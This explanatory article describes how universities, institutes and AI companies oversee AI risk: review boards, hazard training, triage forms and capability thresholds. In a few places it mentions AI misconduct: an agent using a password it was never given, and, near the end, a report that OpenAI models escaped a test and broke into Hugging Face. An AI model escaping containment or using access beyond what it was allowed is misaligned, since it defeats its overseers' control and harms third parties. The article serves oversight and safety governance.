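# Internal oversight of AI risk in research institutions: training, reporting and review bodies

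## Why research institutions need their own oversight of AI risk

Internal oversight of AI risk is the set of people, rules and procedures by which an institution finds and limits the risks of its own AI research. Universities, independent research institutes and AI companies all have some version of it. It covers decisions about whether to start a project, publish a result or release a model, which institutions often make with little outside compulsion. Committees help to make these decisions. Similar committees have existed for longer in medicine, where ethics committees were set up after scandals, and in biology, where biosafety committees were set up after scientists themselves became alarmed.

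The first task of oversight is to find hazards, which are features of a project or model that could lead to harm, whether or not any harm has occurred. An incident is an event in which an AI system or AI research caused harm or broke a safety limit. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not.

### The chain from noticing to acting

Somebody has to notice a hazard and report it to a review body, a committee or board that examines projects or models for risk and advises or decides on them. The review body has to know enough to judge the report. Then somebody with the authority to change or stop the work has to act.

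Suppose a doctoral student trains a language model to find bugs in software, and the model starts to produce working attacks on a program that hospitals use. The research group plans to put the model online on Friday. A student who has never thought about misuse will record a good test score and move on. One who sees the problem but has nobody to tell, or fears the supervisor's anger, will keep quiet. If the student reports it to a committee of clinicians and psychologists, they may reply that the project involves no human subjects. If a competent committee agrees that the model is dangerous and writes to the supervisor, the supervisor may disagree, and a committee that can only advise can do nothing more. In each case the model goes online on Friday, even if the other steps worked well.

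Institutions use triage, escalation and gates to keep oversight from breaking down. Triage sorts projects or reports by risk, so that only some receive a full examination. Escalation passes a matter to someone with more authority to act on it. A gate blocks a project's funding, computing power, publication or release until a reviewer has looked at the project.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that people in AI research often notice risks but have too little authority to act on them. The paper covers military use, where they find many ethics statements and impact assessments but almost no formal power to block a transfer or a deployment. They illustrate the argument with a toy model, which is not evidence for it. The model spreads responsibility evenly over *n* people or offices, and each one after the first coordinates with the rest with probability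 α, so the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is αⁿ⁻¹/*n*. With six actors and α at 0.95, that share is about 13 percent. Perfect coordination would raise it only to 17 percent, because most of the loss comes from dividing by six. A binding veto raises it to 100 percent, but only because the model assumes so.

Institutions can give junior staff, as well as leaders, the authority to stop work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes this for a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). Any member of staff who feared an imminent and extreme risk could trigger a first halt, and longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to give the board a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that continuing poses no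 intolerable risk. Letting any member of staff trigger only the first halt makes sense because a short halt does little harm if the alarm proves false.

### Universities, institutes and companies

At a university, public agencies and foundations pay for much of the research. An academic, called the principal investigator, runs each project from day to day, and the university can withhold money or facilities. If the project studies people, an institutional review board (IRB; in the UK, a research ethics committee) can refuse it. Little of the work is secret because it is meant for publication. Outsiders can therefore check it, but for some AI projects the danger comes from publishing the work.

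An independent institute is funded by donors, foundations or contracts. Its director can stop a project in an afternoon, but in a staff of thirty, reviewers are likely to be friends with the people they review, and a donor who likes a project may be hard to replace.

Investors and customers pay for research at an AI company, and its executives decide which work continues. Much of that work is a trade secret. Outsiders may not know that a model exists during internal deployment, when the company uses it in-house, often before any public release. Many of the decisions therefore fall to company safety committees. They work from a safety framework, the company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Secrecy increases the need for these committees but also makes it harder for anyone else to tell whether they did their job.

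### Degrees of "voluntary"

Here, oversight is voluntary if no law requires the institution to have it or researchers to use it. This definition includes many arrangements between free choice and obligation.

Some institutions have no duty to review their research. The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A privately funded institute that trains models on its own computers can easily fall outside it.

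In other cases, the duty is a condition of funding. *Request for Comment* (2026), published by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in August 2026, sets out a draft biosafety policy that would bind any institution taking NIH funds. The policy would cover all of that institution's biomedical laboratory research with biohazards, including experiments NIH did not fund. Institutions without NIH funds would only be encouraged to follow it. An institution can decline NIH grants, but a large medical school would rarely find that practical.

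A rule can also require a process but leave the judgment to the institution. The Common Rule requires an institutional review board (IRB), a majority vote and written reasons for any refusal. The local board decides whether a study's risks are "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits", and boards differ. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, cites studies of IRBs in which vague risk criteria led to vastly different demands on researchers.

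An institution can also set binding rules for its own staff where no law does. Stanford University, for example, has made an ethics and society review a condition of some research grants.

### What existing committees miss

The IRB seems the obvious body to oversee AI risk because it has strong authority over research, but there are limits on which projects reach it and what it may consider. Under the Common Rule, it can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and it can suspend a study that has caused unexpected serious harm. University officials cannot approve a project without the IRB's approval, though they can turn down one that it has approved.

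The regulation defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. The student with the bug-finding model has no human subjects. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) reports that many IRBs decline to review AI research of this kind. Computer scientists are also less used to asking for review. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes IRBs as historically rare in the field, though becoming more common.

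A second limit applies to studies that do have subjects. Under section 46.111 of the Common Rule, an IRB weighs risks to subjects against benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge expected from the study, but it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" as risks within its responsibility. An IRB could therefore examine how a team recruited volunteers to test a persuasive chatbot, but not what a political campaign might later do with the chatbot.

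The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the federal government, described the resulting gap in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). The committee went through the regulation clause by clause. AI projects often reuse data collected for another purpose, and such reuse is often exempt from review. A project that did need review would probably count as minimal risk and qualify for a waiver of informed consent. The committee expected most IRBs to read the clause on long-range effects as ruling out protection against harm to groups, such as profiling. It also noted that a board may count benefits to society at large but not risks to it. It concluded that much AI research complies with the rules without necessarily protecting the people whose data it uses.

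IRBs consider somewhat more than the text of the regulation suggests. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), SACHRP observed that boards regularly consider risks to people who are not subjects, such as the family of someone in a vaccine trial, and urged them to continue within limits. The University of Washington has widened its reading of "human subject" to include some AI research on data stripped of names, because others might re-identify the people in it. Both moves help people whom a study affects fairly directly, but neither gives an IRB a reason to review a model that writes attack code.

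### The precedent in biology

Biologists faced a similar gap in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying the combined DNA might spread disease. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in certain experiments. The following February, scientists in the field met for four days at Asilomar, in California, to decide how to go on (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*).

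Scientists at the Asilomar conference decided that most recombinant DNA research should resume, with safeguards in proportion to the risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) set out four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than laboratory coats and no eating at the bench, while the highest required air locks, negative air pressure and a shower before leaving. It recommended postponing some experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and growing more than ten liters of a culture able to make harmful products. Principal investigators had to tell their staff about the hazards before work began, and everyone needed training in containment and emergencies. The scientists called their risk estimates provisional and asked for yearly meetings to revise them.

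NIH turned this into formal guidelines in 1976 (CITI Program, *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements*). Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) apply them locally by reviewing hazardous biological research. Jordan counts 1,362 registered IBCs in September 2019. The committees sort experiments by risk. Giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to fight it requires approval from both the committee and the NIH director, while buying genetically modified mice is exempt. The 2026 draft would extend the system to all biohazards and make committees post their minutes and incident reports online.

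Within two years, a voluntary pause had become a condition of federal funding, with a committee on site to apply it. Institutions doing AI research can copy those steps more easily than the technical measures. Biologists could start from existing classes of dangerous pathogens and use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. AI researchers have no comparable list to start from, and once someone has published a model, anyone can copy it.

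### Early proposals for AI review boards

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Yampolskiy and Fox proposed review boards for AI research, modeled on those that review medical research. They would let work on narrow programs, such as ones that sort mail or check spelling, go ahead freely, but they considered research toward general intelligence unethical without careful safety design in advance. A lasting objection to the proposal is that holding back careful researchers may only ensure that someone else develops general intelligence first.

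By 2019 there had been many calls for such oversight, but Jordan, then at Virginia Tech, complained that hardly any gave a design. One exception was guidance for ethics committees based on biomedical ones, which Northeastern University professors John Basl and Ron Sandler wrote with the consulting firm Accenture. The university described the guidance in *Northeastern researchers team up with Accenture to offer a road map*.

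Jordan considered the institutional biosafety committee the best model because it was built for science whose dangers were uncertain. The proposed committee would have at least seven members, with expertise in AI design and programming and at least one person from outside the institution. It would answer narrow questions about the harm a project might do and would not debate the value of AI. Projects would fall into four risk groups, and those in the two highest would go on to a federal committee.

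The groups no longer work well. Jordan defined them mainly by how far a system interferes with human decision-making and welfare, which puts autocorrect in the same group as software that diagnoses patients. The bug-finding model doesn't fit clearly into any of them, though a separate provision on research with military or other harmful uses might cover it. The paper's list of questions has remained more useful, including whether the board can stop research and who is accountable if something goes wrong.

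### The case for oversight from inside, and the case against

Researchers see hazards first because they are present when a model does something unexpected, often months before anyone outside could hear of it, and they know which results are unusual. The scientists at Asilomar relied on this knowledge. They wrote that no classification could anticipate every situation, so each investigator had to judge whether an experiment needed stricter containment than the guidelines suggested. The important decisions also happen inside the institution. Sahoo and colleagues list accepting a grant, choosing a license, publishing and signing a partnership. An outside regulator would learn of most of these only afterward.

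However, the people who build a technology may not know enough to assess all of its risks. The Asilomar statement acknowledged that the molecular biologists who built the new DNA did not generally study how bacteria survive in the wild, and would need help from people who did. Similarly, the team that trained an AI model knows its workings better than anyone but may know nothing about how hospital networks fail.

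The more serious objection is conflict of interest, because the institution that judges the risk also stands to gain from the grant, the paper or the product. Existing rules address part of this problem. The Common Rule bars IRB members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest and requires at least one member from outside the institution. The NIH draft would require two outsiders on a biosafety committee of at least five. These rules deal with a member's stake in a single project but do much less about a stake that every employee shares, and two outsiders cannot outvote three insiders. Jordan lists stacked membership, capture by powerful interests and too little enforcement power among the ways review boards have gone wrong.

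Competition for funding adds to the pressure. In another part of their toy model, Sahoo and colleagues let each institution choose a level of restraint between 0 and 1, knowing that less restrained rivals win funding. With the default values, restraint settles at 0.15. The modelers chose those values themselves, so the figure isn't evidence of how much restraint real institutions would show, but it is plausible enough that competition would reduce it. Sahoo and colleagues also warn that a review can become a substitute for a decision, with the institution recording its deliberations and then going ahead with the project unchanged.

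All this is a reason not to give insiders the final say, but they can still look for risks, since nobody else is there to notice them. Biology long divided oversight this way. Local committees handled most experiments, and until 2019 a national committee held public hearings on those that a local committee or NIH thought needed more scrutiny. SACHRP likewise thought that many harms of AI research reach too far for any single institution to handle and should be addressed at the federal level, and that leaving them to each institution would produce a patchwork of protections. An institution with no national body above it has to get independent judgment by bringing outsiders onto its committee and giving them enough votes to block a project.

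## Training researchers to recognize hazards

A review body depends on researchers and managers to bring it projects and results, so an institution has to train them as well as its reviewers. Reviewers often lack training too. Members of research ethics committees pointed to a shortage of training materials on AI during work on *Looking before we leap* (2022), a study by the UK's Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society.

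### What each role has to learn

After training, a researcher should be able to spot a hazard in a project and know whom to tell, but does not have to determine how serious it is. For example, a doctoral student working on a bug-finding model should recognize that a good test score can also be a sign of danger, and should already know who takes such reports.

The supervisor has a harder decision, because a delay sets the group back and the student may be wrong. Supervisors should learn to hold the release and escalate the concern without waiting for everyone to agree that the danger is real.

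Reviewers have to judge how likely the harm is, who would suffer it and what conditions would make the project acceptable. They also need to recognize when nobody on the committee understands the technique and know which outside expert to call.

All researchers need some practice in spotting potential misuse by asking who else could use a result and for what. Those who train models also need to know about dangerous capabilities, such as writing attack code, which a model can acquire without anyone intending it. They should learn which results in their field ought to alarm them.

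Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set, or that they cannot stop or correct it. It matters most to groups that build agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Researchers in these groups should know to report an agent that used a password nobody gave it, even if it finished its task correctly. Security covers who can copy a model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run it) and which outside networks a system can reach during a test.

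Harm to people outside the study is harder to teach from a list, because researchers may know little about those people. At a series of National Academies workshops, which the University of Virginia described in *Charting a safer path for AI*, Tawanna Dillahunt of the University of Michigan argued for involving the people who could be harmed early on. Dillahunt thought this made a team much more likely to find a harm before release.

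The last part of the course teaches staff how to use the institution's own reporting channels. It is the dullest part and probably the easiest to leave out. Staff need a name and phone number, an idea of what happens after they call, and a second contact in case their concern is about the first.

### Six mock proposals

The Ada Lovelace Institute has published material for practicing most of this. With the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, it wrote six applications to a research ethics committee. All six are fictional so that no real project would come under scrutiny, and the writers ask readers to overlook some implausible science. The applications use the same form, with sections on the project, its data and methods, consent, privacy and security, and other harms.

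Some of the hazards are easy to see. One team wants to study social media algorithms by having participants install an app that records their online activity for three weeks. The applicants call it a VPN, a service people normally install for privacy, and they have nearly finished building it by the time the committee hears of it. Another team plans a game that reads the facial expressions of autistic players and teaches them to recognize emotions. If the software misreads their faces, it could leave players more confused about their own feelings. A third team would collect years of posts from health forums to profile people who promote sodium chlorite, an industrial chemical, as a cure.

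Other proposals look harmless at first. In one, 200 volunteers wear an armband that records muscle signals, which a neural network uses to move a robotic hand. The armband's manufacturer stores the data on its own server, and according to the discussion notes, the same kind of network could help a robot throw a hand grenade. In another, early-career researchers spend a week generating artificial data on iodide in seawater. The project involves no human subjects, but its methods are vague, and other scientists might use the data in climate or air-quality models for which it has not been tested.

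Trainees act as committee members. They first read a proposal with three general questions in mind: what harm it could do to participants and to society, what would reduce that harm, and what else they need to know and from whom. They then turn to an appendix with specific prompts. This order is worth keeping because the prompts name the hazards that trainees are supposed to find for themselves. The exercise does not include model answers.

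The sixth proposal, on gang tattoos, works well as a full session. But none of the six centers on a model with dangerous capabilities or an agent that escapes its operators' control. An institution that trains advanced models should therefore write its own cases, and the bug-finding model could easily become one. The applicants in that case would say that the model helps defenders and involves no human subjects. Halfway through the session, the instructor would hand out a new test result with the first working attack.

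### Working through the tattoo proposal

The applicants want to train a model to predict from a photo of a tattoo which London gang, if any, the tattooed person belongs to. The Metropolitan Police sponsors the project. Police would use the predictions to assess suspects, and prisons would use them to keep members of rival gangs apart. The training data come from a database of more than 1.3 million photos that police and prison officers have taken during arrests, surveillance and interviews with new prisoners. An officer has labeled each photo with a gang or "none". Searching the database by hand for one suspect can take an officer 14 hours.

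The applicants see little wrong with their plan because, they say, the system "merely speeds up a process that humans already do". They argue that the police collected the photos lawfully, that the data contain no names, and that they have removed pictures of faces. They admit that a false match could lead to a harsher sentence and promise to attach a warning that the model is not 100 percent accurate.

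Trainees should question most of this. The labels record officers' opinions, which the applicants cannot check. Nobody seems to have told the people in the photos that the images of their tattoos might be used to train a model. A code links all the pictures of each person, and a distinctive set of tattoos can identify someone without a name. The system could support racial profiling, or lead staff to put a prisoner in a cell with a rival. Other agencies may later ask for access. The writers' prompts cover all of these points.

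Trainees could more easily miss a sentence near the end of the form, where the applicants say they will follow their tests with live trials on new prisoners and arrestees. These trials would be an experiment on people in custody and could affect where they sleep and how long they stay, but the prompts do not mention them. The trials also have a technical flaw. The applicants want to compare predictions with each person's "actual affiliation", but they do not explain how they would learn it. If they ask the officers, a high score may only mean that the model reproduces the officers' opinions.

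The applicants also mention that future research might predict a person's role in a gang. A careful reviewer would make clear that approval of the present project does not cover that research.

The session can end with a task for each role. Researchers write the three-sentence message they would send if they were on this team and had doubts. Managers decide whether the team may access the photos while it waits for an answer. Reviewers draft their conditions, including what they would require before any live trial.

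### Evidence from research-ethics courses

There is little direct evidence on training people to spot AI hazards. The closest evidence comes from courses in the responsible conduct of research, which cover subjects such as authorship, data handling and the treatment of human subjects. *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* (Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues, 2022) combined 75 results from 30 studies of such courses, all published between 1990 and early 2020.

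They expressed each result as a standardized difference, *g* = *J*(*M*₁ − *M*₂)/*s*. *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average scores with and without training, *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, and *J* is a correction that shrinks results from small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means training raised the average score by half a standard deviation.

| Outcome | What the tests covered | Average *g* | Number of results |
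|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Recalling rules and concepts | 0.64 | 28 |
| Judgment | Reasoning about what to do | 0.41 | 23 |
| Sensitivity | Noticing an ethical problem | 0.42 | 13 |
| Attitude | Endorsing norms of good research | 0.46 | 6 |
| Behavior | Actual or planned conduct, courage, confidence | 0.69 | 5 |

Sensitivity is the measure closest to spotting a hazard, and courses improved it moderately. The figure for behavior is the highest, but it is based on five results and combines what people did with what they planned to do and how confident they felt. It is therefore weak evidence that trained researchers act differently at work.

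Learners did best in courses that had them imagine how they would personally deal with a problem, including the emotions and pressures involved. These courses had an average effect of 0.63 on judgment and 1.01 on knowledge, compared with 0.13 and 0.48 for courses that treated cases as intellectual puzzles. The advantage remained after Katsarov and colleagues controlled for other features of the courses. Many teachers would not expect this, since half of the 99 research-integrity teachers in a European survey thought that discussing cases was the best approach.

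Learners who applied ethical guidelines in class gained more knowledge, but their judgment did not improve. Across all outcomes, courses without guidelines did better than courses that covered them superficially. Katsarov and colleagues suspect that people think less hard about a problem once someone has given them the solution. This is a reason for AI training to start with a case and introduce the institution's list of risk categories afterward.

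A 2017 meta-analysis by Watts and colleagues found larger effects for courses under eight hours than for those of 16 hours or more. Katsarov and colleagues suggest this was because short courses often tested only knowledge, which is easier to improve than judgment. In their own later analysis, courses of more than five hours did better overall, but going beyond ten hours added little. Classes that mixed disciplines did no worse than others, so an institution can train engineers and clinicians together.

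These findings indicate the direction of effects more reliably than their size. Katsarov and colleagues chose their final statistical models from hundreds of candidates. Their model for judgment explains 98 percent of the variation between only 23 results, which suggests it may fit these studies too closely to predict others. Studies without a control group tended to show larger gains, especially in knowledge. No study found a significant gain on the Defining Issues Test, a widely used general test of moral reasoning.

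Marušić and colleagues (2016) were more pessimistic in *Interventions to prevent misconduct and promote integrity in research and publication*. They accepted only studies with a comparison group and found 31, with 9,571 participants. Most of the studies dealt with plagiarism, and many participants were students. Training had some effect on attitudes but little or no lasting effect on knowledge. The stricter requirement for comparison groups may explain part of the disagreement with the later review.

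Marušić and colleagues could not tell whether training affected misconduct itself, and they found no study that measured changes across a whole organization. Practical exercises seemed to reduce plagiarism, which fits the later finding that practice works better than theory. They also found that the design of a journal's form changed how truthfully people described their contributions to a paper. A well-placed question on a project form might likewise help researchers notice a hazard, even without a course.

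Training can also do harm. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports that the intervention failed and seemed, if anything, to encourage people to rationalize. The paper also cites evidence that ethics training can make people overconfident in their ability to handle problems. An overconfident AI researcher may decide alone that a model is safe to release, so courses should include cases where the right response is to ask someone else.

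### Choosing a format

An online module is cheap and reaches everyone, including students who join mid-year. It suits material that people have to know, such as contacts and procedures. Katsarov and colleagues found that individual study worked especially well for knowledge, and that online courses did about as well as classroom ones.

Case discussion lets people hear what colleagues from other fields would worry about. A security specialist and a psychologist will notice different things in the tattoo proposal. The weakness of case discussion is that people can enjoy discussing somebody else's mistake without imagining themselves making it. Giving each person a role, a deadline and something to lose should help.

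An embedded ethicist works inside a research group and sees its results as they appear. The two reviews of training barely cover this arrangement, so the case for it rests on reasoning rather than their findings. Many hazards appear after training ends, and an ethicist who attends the weekly meeting might hear about a group's first working attack within days. But the arrangement costs a salary, the ethicist may come to depend on the group's goodwill, and researchers may start to leave all concern about hazards to the ethicist. An ethicist who knows nothing about computer security could miss attack code.

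In a rehearsal, staff act out an incident. For example, the organizer might tell a student that a model has produced an attack, and everyone then responds as they would in a real incident, including calling the actual phone numbers. This tests the procedures as well as the people, and can reveal problems that a quiz would not, such as a phone that nobody answers.

The closest evidence comes from role play. In the studies Katsarov and colleagues reviewed, courses with role play had an average effect of 0.62 on judgment, compared with 0.33 for courses with case discussion. No single teaching method stood out once they controlled for other features, so personal involvement probably matters more than the acting.

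Rehearsals can fail if people feel watched. At the National Academies workshops, Tara Behrend of Michigan State University described students in an AI-based surgical simulation who avoided mistakes because they feared the system would record them, but who had not learned more. An institution should keep individuals' rehearsal mistakes out of performance reviews, because otherwise people will do whatever looks safe.

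A sensible program would give everyone a short module, give researchers a case session with assigned roles, and have managers and reviewers rehearse an incident once a year. Adding all the other formats is unlikely to help, since Katsarov and colleagues found that courses with more teaching methods tended to do worse. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that institutions share cases, so each would not have to write its own.

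### The EU's AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, makes some training a legal duty for providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, providers and deployers must now take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate AI systems for them. They must consider those people's knowledge and experience and the setting in which they use the system.

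The amended article does not require anyone to reach a particular level. The European Commission had wanted to drop the direct duty and leave governments to encourage training, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping the duty in this weaker form. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply.

Under the scope provisions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duty applies to providers anywhere in the world that sell in the EU. It also applies to deployers, meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for more than personal purposes. 9am.works, a site for freelancers, interprets this to include a freelancer who drafts a proposal with an AI assistant. A university whose admissions office uses a chatbot would also count.

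The AI literacy duty is less useful for research than it sounds. The act contains exemptions for research, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, so a laboratory that builds a model purely for study may fall outside it. The act defines AI literacy as the knowledge and skills to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A university could meet that standard for its admissions office without teaching any doctoral students to recognize a dangerous capability.

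### When training becomes a box to tick

One objection to requiring training without a set level of competence is that institutions will buy an online module, record that everyone has finished it and change nothing else. Experience with research-integrity training gives some support to this objection. Most researchers in a seven-country Springer Nature survey strongly supported mandatory training, but few of those who took a course had to show that they understood it, according to Research Information's *Widespread international disparities in research integrity training*. Katsarov and colleagues found that people gained less knowledge from mandatory courses than from voluntary ones.

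Voluntary training might miss the researchers who most need it, so an institution can keep the requirement and check whether the course works. Completion rates are weak evidence that it does. Warning signs include people finishing an hour-long module in ten minutes, nobody ever failing the test, and cases that have not changed in three years. It is a worse sign if staff cannot say whom they would call about a hazard.

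A better check is to give people an unfamiliar mock proposal with a hazard in its details a few months after the course, and ask what they would do. They should also get a harmless proposal, since a course that teaches people to flag everything would overload the reviewers. Most institutions cannot train everyone at once, so they could choose at random who goes first and compare those people's answers with those of colleagues still waiting.

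Randomized comparisons of training are practical. *Building research capacity in Botswana* (Barchi, Kasimatis-Singleton and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2010 trial that randomly assigned university faculty and current or prospective ethics committee members to two versions of an online program that followed in-person seminars. An AI institute with a few hundred staff could run a similar trial in one year. If the trained group finds no more hazards than the group still waiting for training, the institute should replace the course, even if all staff have certificates.

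## Identifying hazards and deciding which projects need review

Trained researchers will refer more projects than reviewers can read closely, so an institution needs triage. Before work starts, the researcher fills in a short screening form. Someone outside the research group uses the answers to place the project in a risk tier. The tier determines whether the project needs no review, one reviewer or the full board.

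### From the form to a route

Researchers who have to say whether their own project is dangerous will mostly say no. It works better to ask them for facts:

1. Will you train or modify a model, and with how much computing power?
2. Does the work involve computer security, dangerous chemicals or organisms, surveillance or persuasion?
3. Will a model run code, use the internet or hold passwords, and who can stop it?
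4. Who outside the team will get the results, and will they get the model's weights?
5. Whose data will you use, and whom could a wrong output affect?
6. Does the project continue another project or supply a part for one?

Staff should treat "I don't know" on the form as a yes, and can then apply fixed rules. If a project has no worrying answers, it goes ahead and staff keep its form on file. A project with one worrying answer and limited reach, such as an agent that runs code on an isolated machine, goes to one reviewer. A project that combines a dangerous field with public release or internet access goes to the full board. The single reviewer should be free to move a project up a tier but should need a colleague's agreement to move it down.

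The student's bug-finding model would go to the full board under these rules because it involves computer security and the group plans to put it online. If the group kept the model on an isolated machine and published only its average score, one reviewer might be enough.

Projects that need review also need a longer form. Jordan said it should include the team's expertise, the systems the team will produce, network access and security measures, ties to industry, and a plan for sharing results. Researchers would also declare any dual use, meaning that the work could serve harmful as well as good purposes.

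### Jordan's tiers

Jordan's risk groups follow those in biosafety, which depend on how severe the harm could be and whether anyone can prevent or treat it. Alongside the four groups for AI programs, Jordan proposed four for autonomous systems. A robot vacuum cleaner falls into the lowest of these, and a fully autonomous humanoid robot into the highest. Jordan's design has six routes:

| Route | Example |
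|---|---|
| Exempt | A teaching demonstration on a system with no network connection |
| Notify the committee before starting | Reverse-engineering an existing system when the outcome is uncertain |
| Committee approval | Testing a learning algorithm without human or animal contact |
| Committee and IRB approval, with federal advice | A pilot of a self-correcting algorithm with monitored volunteers |
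| Committee review, with federal advice on containment | Deploying a self-replicating system on a loosely controlled network |
| Committee and federal review | Deploying a system with no reliable off switch |

The route depends on more than the risk group. Group 3 appears in three of the six routes, and the choice among them depends mostly on where the system will run and who will come into contact with it. This part of the design has held up better than the groups themselves, since a model that is harmless on a laptop can be dangerous on an open network.

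Jordan's exemption for buying a commercial AI system to study also needs changing. Read broadly, it would let a laboratory buy access to an agent and, without telling anyone, measure how well it breaks into networks. The three strictest routes need changing too, because they rely on a federal committee that Jordan also proposed. A university without such a committee would have to find outside experts for its hardest cases.

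### Changes that reopen a review

A project can change so much that the form submitted for it is no longer accurate. In medicine, the Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of principles for research on people, requires a committee to approve every amendment to a study. AI researchers may change their code several times a day, so their institution needs a short list of the changes that require another review.

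Of the changes that can trigger a review, an increase in computing power is the easiest to measure. The changelog of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of Claude's developer, Anthropic, includes such a trigger. From October 2024, the company planned a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements. Effective compute combines computing power with gains in the efficiency of algorithms, so a team that doubled both its computing power and its efficiency would reach the fourfold mark. Lawmakers also use computing power as a trigger. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a separate document for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its scope depends on legal compute thresholds, but the company's own risk thresholds do not.

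Giving a model new tools can make it more dangerous, even without further training. A model that could only suggest code may then be able to run it, send email or log in to a server. The reviewer should reassess the project before the team connects a new tool.

Releasing a model's weights needs a separate review because nobody can reliably undo it. Approval to train a model should therefore never include approval to release its weights.

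Internal deployment is easier to overlook because the model isn't released outside the institution. But colleagues may give it access to private code and data that it didn't have during testing, and they may start to rely on it.

Institutions should not depend on researchers to remember to ask for another review when a project changes. Whoever runs the computing cluster can hold any job larger than the approved size, and whoever manages the institution's public repository can ask for a review number before uploading model weights. For the second review, one reviewer can usually check just the answers that have changed.

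### Capability thresholds at AI companies

AI companies rely more on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company plans or promises stronger safeguards. Jordan's committee would sort projects by their descriptions before work begins, but a threshold applies to what a model can do, which developers often learn only after much of the training is done.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out serious sabotage, and one for automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical.

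| | Jordan | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | A committee at the institution | The company's own experts | The company, with advice from an internal group of leaders |
| When | Before a project starts | Every three to six months, and when a significantly more capable model goes public | Before deployment, and during development for Critical capabilities |
| What a high rating sets off | Wider review, up to federal level | The company's planned safeguards and, in some cases, outside review | Safeguards before deployment for High, and during development as well for Critical |

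Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard such triggers are to write. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective compute, the doubled rate is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9²).

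Anthropic revised this definition twice within five months of adopting it in February 2026. In the July revision, it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, keeping overall progress steady, because the trend would then be likely to continue rather than accelerate. The threshold is a sensible way to detect runaway progress, but a company that used it to decide when to review its use of agents might start late, since agents could be doing a large share of the research before the overall rate doubled.

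On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Both statements can be true, but Anthropic's duty to get outside review applies to heavily redacted reports on models past the threshold, and a finding about future models does not clearly trigger it.

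Crossing a threshold used to have a firmer consequence. Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance think tank GovAI. Since February 2026, the strongest safeguards have been recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to meet alone. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It now has to delay only in narrow circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It can still choose to stop, and on November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is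 pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

OpenAI first had to deal with a Critical finding in August 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that level for Astra, a model still in development. It confirmed the finding on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

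OpenAI acted before it had confirmation. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation for Astra and monitoring of all its use with tools. Many Astra workloads stopped until staff could move them to more secure systems. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown partly to Astra and partly to an incident in which its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evidence therefore does not show what the threshold alone would have achieved.

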